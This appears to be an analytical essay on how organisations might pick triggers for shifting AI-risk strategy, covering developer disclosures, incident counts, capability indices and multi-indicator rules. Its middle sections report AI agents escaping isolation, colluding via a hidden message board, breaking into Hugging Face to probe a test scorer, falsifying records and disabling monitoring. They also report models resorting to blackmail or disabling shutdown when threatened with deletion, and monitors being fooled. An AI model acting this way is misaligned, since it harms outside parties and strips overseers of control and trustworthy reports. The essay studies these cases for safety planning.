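| Chance it announces, if it has crossed | 60% | 90% |
| Chance it announces, if it hasn't | 5% | 40% |
| Chance it has crossed, given an announcement | 84% | 49% |
| Chance it has crossed, given no announcement | 15% | 7% |

When announcing that a threshold has been crossed is against a developer's interest, an announcement should nearly convince outsiders, while the absence of one only halves their estimate of the probability that it has been crossed. When the announcement flatters the developer, outsiders should think it about as likely as not that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's November determination is somewhere between these two cases, and without METR's assessment a cautious planner would have been right to wait for more evidence.

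When a developer denies that a threshold has been crossed, it helps to check which period the denial covers and whether its wording is less confident than the previous one. Anthropic's August report described the situation on July 15, so anyone still relying on it in early November had information almost four months old. Anthropic was also already losing confidence in its denials by August. Declining confidence across a series of denials is a warning, even if the developer doesn't intend it as one.

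A developer's confidence is a poor guide by itself. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic stated flatly that the model did not cross the company's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by mid-July. A denial deserves more weight if the developer says what result would have changed its mind, or if an outside reviewer has seen the evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a good example of such a review. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

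Silence is the hardest to interpret, because it can mean that a developer found nothing, didn't look, or hasn't decided what to say. It is most informative when a company removes a statement it used to make. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic deleted the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Anthropic also explained the change, but the deletion would have been worth acting on even without an explanation.

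The February policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due between November 2026 and February 2027. A late report would be a small reason for concern. If a developer has published no thresholds, outsiders have no schedule to check and no earlier wording to compare, so its silence shouldn't reassure them.

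## Should misbehavior by AI systems be a trigger?

Misbehavior is appealing as a trigger largely because people can notice it without a benchmark or threshold. A developer also can't keep quiet about a break-in at another company as easily as about a test result. For example, on July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that intruders had gotten into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own AI agents.

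### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do if it tries, while propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation, including things nobody asked for. A capability score doesn't measure propensity, because testers tell the model to do the task. A model with a perfect score on a hacking test might never attack anything without permission, while a much weaker model might constantly attempt unauthorized attacks and fail.

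After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the computers around it during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The change in setup didn't make the model less skilled at hacking. A model's propensity to misbehave depends heavily on the situation, so a trigger based on propensity has to specify the situation as well as the behavior.

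### Why counting incidents is misleading

A single confirmed incident proves that a kind of misbehavior is possible, but not that it is common. The number of incidents people hear about depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × chance of misbehavior per use × chance that someone notices and reports it

If use grows by half and the chance that someone reports a given instance of misbehavior grows by a third, reports double even though the models behave as before.

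The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Some of the increase may have come from people looking harder for incidents after the Hugging Face news. According to Eastern Eye, most of the recorded incidents did no significant harm, but the Observatory rated a growing share as more severe. That share is probably more informative than the total, since heavier use should raise the total but not the share.

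A trigger based on the number of incidents also depends on how incidents are defined. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents," according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A trigger of 100 incidents could have fired in a single month using the Observatory's list and still not have fired using the attorney general's.

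Companies discover some incidents only by searching for them. TechFeed reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after it concluded that it had probably reached a real system.

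### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It intended the agents to work separately and offline, but some got onto the internet and left messages for one another on an internal server. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a server outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

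In an evaluation called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. On July 8, agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board. By July 11, they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by July 19 they had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation. The company says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and didn't affect OpenAI's customer data.

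METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained a code and fail them for cheating. Their main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how codes were obtained.

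The agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 percent quickly joined in, though a few agents refused. About 7 percent of the agents whose records METR studied had falsified part of those records, apparently as small tests. When they explained why they wanted to tamper, their aim was to fool the scorer rather than people.

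The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and seven agreed questions. They couldn't run the main model involved, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The agreement also excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, the questions a planner would most want answered.

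OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On November 16, California sued the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. Both could be right, and if so, the other labs also have reason to act.

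### The same facts, different plans

People who accept this account draw very different lessons from it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating computers that run untrusted code and tracking passwords and other credentials. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considered the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to powerful models makes software harder to secure. A person could accept either lesson without expecting dangerous AI to arrive sooner.

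The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) groups the break-in with two other incidents, including one in which a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during an authorized British test. The institute rates them Level 2 on its scale for loss of control and asks whether the leading labs have crossed a shared capability threshold. If they have, changing one company's test procedures won't be enough.

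Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives the most alarmed reading in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be capable of running a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and that they could then bring newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring. Someone who agrees with her should drop most work that can't help within half a year.

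A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. The evidence for this is mixed, because the attack grew out of attempts to pass a test, but OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group. Better tasks and instructions should prevent much of the misbehavior if agents misbehave only in pursuit of assigned tasks, but will do less if agents develop shared goals of their own.

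Either reading of the incident supports some changes. Developers should monitor internal tests as carefully as the products they sell. OpenAI had not run its monitors on these evaluations, and it says the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Control researchers should plan for hundreds of agents that help one another.

Governments have reason to prepare independent investigations. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI could redact the findings and refuse access next time. They suggested legislation that would force companies to accept investigators once an incident passes a preset severity. That would be a good trigger because it ties a definite event to one response that officials can prepare now. The incident gives a group working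 on biological weapons risks much less reason to change its plans.

### Did the trigger go off years ago?

Some people argue that misbehavior should already have changed everyone's plans. They propose retroactive if-then commitments, under which companies would act as if they had made promises several years ago and now had to keep them. A promise written in 2020 might have been to pause development if AI behavior looked deceptive or misaligned, or if AI pretended to be aligned.

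AI models have since done these things, or come close. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), for example, describes models that cheated on tests while aware that users wouldn't want them to. Nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, so on this argument companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on some and companies have adopted them. Doubts about whether a particular case counts don't matter much, since the point is to act when a system looks potentially dangerous, before anyone is sure.

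One reply is that much of the early evidence came from contrived tests. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86 percent of trials when people threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18 percent when researchers removed an instruction to consider how the situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In another, models disabled a shutdown mechanism because they were confused about which instruction took priority, and they stopped once researchers clarified this.

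This reply has been weaker since July, because nobody designed ExploitGym to provoke misbehavior and the servers at Hugging Face were real. The test's flaws did contribute to the misbehavior, since 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. One LessWrong commenter wants developers to stop using the test for that reason. But customers will also give agents impossible jobs by accident, so agents will face this kind of pressure even if developers drop the test.

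Another reply is that the imagined promise is too loosely worded. Behavior that looks deceptive or misaligned could include inventing search results, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in one of Anthropic's tests because the results it received contained planted, defamatory claims about the company and it took them for an attack. No company made this promise in 2020, and anyone drafting it now knows what has happened since. The if-then commitments Karnofsky described for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 depend on a model's capabilities rather than its behavior.

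But a commitment about behavior can be specific. OpenAI now has automatic alerts for dangerous actions by its models. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule specifies the event, the response, the deadline, and what happens if nobody is sure.

The remaining explanation is that standards slipped because each new incident was only a little worse than the last. OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. Its response to the break-in came closer to what the imagined promise required. It paused one stage of training for its latest models and moved staff to safety work. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after describing these measures.

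The retroactive argument is more convincing as a criticism of shifting standards than as a plan. A pause that lasts until safety researchers agree might never end, and companies that expect this have little reason to start one. Without a record of the standards people held in 2020, nobody can show exactly how far they have moved, which is a good reason to write down today's standards.

### Means, motive and opportunity

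In May 2026, two months before the break-in, METR published a more structured way to judge this danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR then weighed three kinds of evidence, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes:

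- **Means** are the harmful actions agents could take. They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was cheap to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Motive** is whether they might attempt harmful actions. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.
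- **Opportunity** is whether an attempt could succeed despite safeguards. Monitoring caught many real cases of misbehavior, but its quality varied and people could disable or fool it.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. The agents couldn't have kept a large one running if the company had made a determined effort to find it and shut it down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

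This is a better use of incidents than counting them. A serious incident usually requires means, motive and opportunity, so a year without one might only mean that one of the three was missing. At OpenAI in July, the agents had the skill to break in, a reason to do so, and an opportunity because nobody had turned on the monitors.

An outside organization could adopt a trigger such as "METR finds that agents could plausibly sustain a rogue deployment against an active investigation." This trigger would depend on METR's judgment and the companies' cooperation. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without METR saying so, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in July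 METR urged companies to log incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones. If companies did this, the next assessment would have much better evidence about motive.

### When fewer incidents are bad news

Incidents and capability measures have different weaknesses as triggers:

| Property | Incidents | Capability measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Short, and sometimes none | Months or years, if the trend holds |
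| Clarity | People can often agree on what happened, but not why | People can agree on the score, but not what it means |
| Gaming | Developers can avoid looking or keep quiet | Developers can train for the test or hold a model back |
| Connection to risk | Close for loss of control, weak for most misuse | Close for misuse, incomplete for loss of control |

At OpenAI, about six and a half weeks passed between an agent's first unintended internet access and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. That was long enough to turn on monitoring, but not to develop a new way of training models. An organization whose response takes longer to prepare needs an earlier trigger based on a capability trend.

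Using incidents as triggers could also discourage companies from reporting them. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that disclosed less would have given the state less to cite. Torr, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, suspects that some companies have been less forthcoming. Requiring every developer to search for and report incidents would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

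More capable systems may also hide their failures better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that a competent misaligned model will act where it has an innocent excuse. Cotra notes that the July agents weren't trying very hard to deceive people, but could easily have done so, and she isn't sure that the next warning will be as clear. A fall in reported incidents could mean that models behave better or that they conceal more. Planners should respond when severe incidents increase, but shouldn't relax just because incidents become rarer.

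To tell these explanations apart, developers can test their monitors with planted misbehavior. A METR researcher did this at Anthropic by playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the attempts almost immediately. The models are probably behaving better if real incidents become rarer while monitors keep catching planted cases. If monitors begin to miss planted cases, a safety team should treat that as a trigger, even if nobody has reported an incident for months.

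## Are several indicators better than one?

A fall in reported incidents is reassuring only if the monitors still catch incidents planted as tests, so a safety team needs a second indicator to interpret the first. A team can combine several indicators into a composite index (a single number made from many measures), adopt a rule such as acting when two of three pass their thresholds, or view them side by side on a dashboard and decide by judgment.

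### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average of benchmark scores is a poor index, because developers run their models on different benchmarks and an easy one counts as much as a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids these problems by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The method comes from educational testing, where researchers needed to compare students who had taken different exams. In mid-2026 Epoch AI's index used 41 benchmarks. METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

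Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI fits all three quantities to the scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

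The index uses overlaps between benchmarks to compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 30 percent on one test and model B scores 70 percent on it, while on a harder test B scores 30 percent and model C scores 70 percent. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, each gap is worth about 17 points on the index, so C is 34 points ahead of A even though they never took the same test. Errors spread through the same overlaps. If B's developer trains it for the first test and its score there rises to 85 percent, C's lead over A grows to 43 points, though neither A nor C has changed. With 41 benchmarks, a single inflated score distorts the index much less, but if most developers train for most of the tests, the errors won't cancel out.

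Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of the table extend Epoch AI's figures using the formula.

| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
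| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Between index scores of 160 and 170, ARC-AGI is nearly saturated, while WeirdML still separates the models by 11 or 12 points. Including ARC-AGI in a plain average would make progress look slower. In the index, ARC-AGI mostly stops helping to rank the best models but still helps to place older ones.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* slightly overstates the case when it calls the index "saturation-proof." Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that scored nearly perfectly on everything would have no index score until somebody built harder tests. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so somebody has to keep building new ones.

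METR also has an index, which Kinniment and colleagues call MCI in their November update. The update covers METR's evaluations of abilities relevant to AI research, so MCI probably measures something narrower than Epoch AI's index does.

### What a single number hides

The weights in an index like this come from the statistical fit rather than from anyone's direct choice. For a model scoring near 145 on the index, ARC-AGI would affect the estimate about seven times as much as WeirdML if both tests were equally noisy, because a score's influence grows with the square of the slope. Someone who thinks WeirdML is closer to real research would want it to count more than ARC-AGI. After launching the index, Epoch AI said it planned to let users pick their own benchmarks "in case you disagree with our choices."

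A single scale also assumes that models differ mainly in one general ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, which a single difficulty score can't explain, and instead fits a version of the index with four skills. For a planner worried about one danger, this assumption is the main weakness of a single scale, because a model could get much better at planning laboratory work while its index score hardly moved.

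People who accept the index can still disagree about what its trend shows. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. METR's estimate is 1.9 times, and the difference matters because a one-time jump doesn't add to later growth. Epoch AI's method for spotting acceleration, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is also limited because it looks for a single date at which progress sped up, and Epoch AI admits that real accelerations may be more gradual.

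An index can still serve as a trigger if the planner specifies the details. A trigger such as "the index reaches 165" should also name the version of the index, because the people who run an index keep improving it. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one such revision, which gave the index better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Translating 165 into expected scores on particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI does in a chart, would also help people know what kind of model they are waiting for.

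### Any one, any two or all three

One rule is to keep the indicators separate and count how many have fired. Suppose an organization watches three independent indicators. Each has a 20 percent chance of giving a false alarm in a year without a real change, and a 70 percent chance of detecting the change in a year with one. The last column assumes a real change happens in one year out of ten.

| The organization acts when | False alarms | Real changes caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
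|---|---|---|---|
| Its only indicator fires | 20% | 70% | 28% |
| Any one of three fires | 49% | 97% | 18% |
| Any two fire | 10% | 78% | 46% |
| All three fire | 1% | 34% | 83% |

Acting when two of three indicators are met gives half as many false alarms as relying on a single indicator, and fewer misses. Acting on any one of the three reduces misses but adds false alarms, and waiting for all three does the reverse. A group that can easily reverse its response should act on any one indicator. A theory group that would have to disband might want to wait for all three, but it would then miss two out of three real changes.

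### Three thermometers in the same oven

Those figures assume the indicators are independent, and indicators of AI progress mostly aren't. Suppose a shared cause gives all three the same reading half the time, and they otherwise behave as before. The two-of-three rule then gives 15 percent false alarms and catches 74 percent of real changes, which halves its advantage over a single indicator. If all three always give the same reading, the advantage disappears.

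The damage is worst for people who wait for every indicator to agree. Their false alarm rate rises from about 1 percent to 10 percent, and the chance that a unanimous alarm is real falls from 83 percent to 36 percent, even though they would feel almost certain.

Developers create this kind of shared cause when they train for the same skills that the indicators measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where programs can check the answers. Progress on WeirdML, tested without outside tools, had not sped up in the same way, though there were too few early data to be confident. Together, the three metrics are closer to one piece of evidence for acceleration in programming and mathematics than to three for a general acceleration, and the WeirdML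 result is weak evidence against acceleration elsewhere.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, uses the Epoch index to check the faster growth in time horizons. This check can help catch a mistake in METR's statistics, but not the effect of developers training for programming tests of every kind. Indicators can also agree because one was calculated from the other. When METR hasn't tested a model, people sometimes estimate its time horizon from its Epoch index score, as in the extrapolations that Naam criticizes, so a dashboard with both figures would show the same evidence twice.

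A planner should therefore pick indicators that would go wrong for different reasons. Training for the test can inflate benchmark scores, price cuts can distort revenue, and staff surveys can mislead because people are poor judges of how fast they work. These three indicators share fewer sources of error than three coding benchmarks do, even if each is a worse measure than the best benchmark. But they also respond at different speeds, so a rule that requires two of them may have to wait for the second to respond.

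### What belongs on a dashboard

The most careful public list of indicators for automated AI research comes from a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, sort 14 indicators into three groups:

- **Broad abilities.** Can AI finish long tasks, handle messy ones with vague goals, and pick up new facts and skills as it works? These may move early, but apart from time horizons there were few good measures of them.
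- **Benchmarks of AI research.** These form a ladder that goes from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting a research strategy. They may also move early, but they don't reflect real working conditions.
- **Signs inside companies.** These include how developers divide research spending between staff and AI, whom they hire, how large a task they delegate, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. Such signs reflect real use, but they may come late and companies may keep them secret.

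Toner and colleagues mark six indicators as especially valuable and six as especially easy to collect. Only three are in both groups: long tasks, measurements of research progress, and researchers' impressions. Two of these depend on what companies are willing to share, and impressions have misled people before.

Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, which are near the top of the ladder, and they warn that data on the upper rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to move between rungs instead. If it took two years to get from the first rung to the second and one year from the second to the third, that would be some evidence about when it will reach the fourth. METR's recent attempts to test models on designing evaluations are a start on measuring the third rung.

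Hiring figures could fail in a different way. If AI takes over research quickly, companies may sideline their human staff before they change whom they hire or fire, so the figures wouldn't show the shift while it was happening.

Other dashboards include AI Forecast Ledger, which sorts news by the forecasts it is relevant to, and the AI Futures Project's comparison of real events with its own scenario. An overall average of such checks is easy to quote, but a planner concerned about one danger needs the individual results.

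Among evaluators, METR has the most ambitious approach to combining indicators. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed assessing each developer using real-world effects, capability tests, extrapolated trends and information requested from the company, then combining the results into a public judgment about the industry. Its 2026 work on rogue deployments and on Anthropic's research roughly followed this pattern. But readers can't redo METR's weighing of the evidence there because of Anthropic's redactions.

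Governments could in principle see more. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give detailed figures privately to the government and general ones to the public. They note that the EU's code of practice and California's transparency law did little to reveal indicators of this kind. But some participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally, and Toner and colleagues caution that strict mandates could give companies' lawyers more say over what they share. They add that a list written into law could become outdated.

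### Why the same evidence convinces both sides

Some of the workshop's participants expect AI research to take off, and others expect it to plateau. Toner and colleagues found that both groups could explain away contrary evidence.

In one example, models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a limit on general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames bad software around the model and predicts a sudden catch-up once somebody fixes it. When AI automates a growing share of research tasks, the person who expects fast progress sees the start of a feedback loop. Now the person who expects slow progress discounts the evidence, arguing that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so developers are only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

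If both camps would have given a 70 percent chance to AI writing most of the code by now, seeing it happen shouldn't change either camp's mind, so neither is being unreasonable by keeping its view. Ten more indicators that both camps predict equally well wouldn't help settle the disagreement.

Davidson gives a more recent case, in which Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. Someone who doubts that AI labor was the reason has to conclude that a given amount of research effort produces more progress than they had thought, which also makes a runaway feedback loop more likely. So two people can read the same report and change their minds about different links in the chain.

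The indicators worth tracking are those for which the camps predict different results. One candidate from CSET's list is whether researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't do. People who expect humans to stay central predict that they will, while people who expect full automation predict that such work will run out. A foundation could ask an advocate of each view to write down what they expect to see in twelve months, then put the indicators on which their predictions differ most at the top of its dashboard.

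### When does anybody have to act?

A dashboard of several indicators has no threshold, so doing nothing never breaks a commitment. If time horizons are up, revenue is flat and incidents are ambiguous, the easiest decision is to meet again next quarter, and people can postpone acting this way for years without ever deciding to ignore the danger.

The best argument for one simple trigger is that people can easily plan around it and check it. If a foundation announces that it will move its money when METR's 80 percent time horizon reaches 40 hours, its staff and grantees can plan for the change, and anyone can check whether it kept its word. Other organizations can adopt the same threshold. A rule that requires two of three indicators to cross their thresholds is nearly as easy to check if all the thresholds are public, but people can dispute three measurements instead of one. It is also somewhat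 harder to game, since a developer would have to distort two of the measurements.

Whether to use one indicator or several depends partly on who has to be convinced. An organization deciding privately can use a more complicated rule, because only its own staff need to follow it. A treaty or a joint pledge probably needs a single number, even if that number is wrong more often.

Those who still prefer judgment can borrow from OpenAI's rule for severe alerts, under which staff should pause an activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. A board could likewise decide that the organization will switch its priorities on June 1 unless a majority votes against it and publishes its reasons. The board could still be wrong, but it couldn't delay the switch by failing to decide.

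### A cheap alarm and an expensive test

The organization can also use its indicators in sequence. When one that is easy to measure gives a signal, the organization runs a more demanding test, and it changes strategy only on the basis of that test. Doctors screen for disease this way, and Koessler and colleagues would similarly use training compute as a first filter.

Any one of the same three independent indicators could be enough to start the test. If the test catches 90 percent of the real changes it examines and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases (invented figures), and its errors are unrelated to the indicators' errors, the two stages together catch 88 percent of real changes with 5 percent false alarms. Both figures are better than those from requiring two of the three indicators to agree. The organization would have to run the test in about 54 percent of years.

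The first stage should be sensitive, even if that means more false alarms, because a later test can rule those out but can't recover a change that the first stage missed. If the organization ran the test only when all three indicators fired, it would run fewer tests but catch only 31 percent of real changes.

Two stages also take longer than one. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow 1.6-fold during an investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, and almost fivefold during an eight-month laboratory trial. The first threshold has to be lower by the same factor. While the test runs, the organization can take steps that are easy to undo, such as freezing new four-year grants or asking two researchers to draft the new plan.

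A funder should also arrange the test before the first alarm, because negotiating with a developer, hiring graders and choosing a pass mark could easily take longer than the test.
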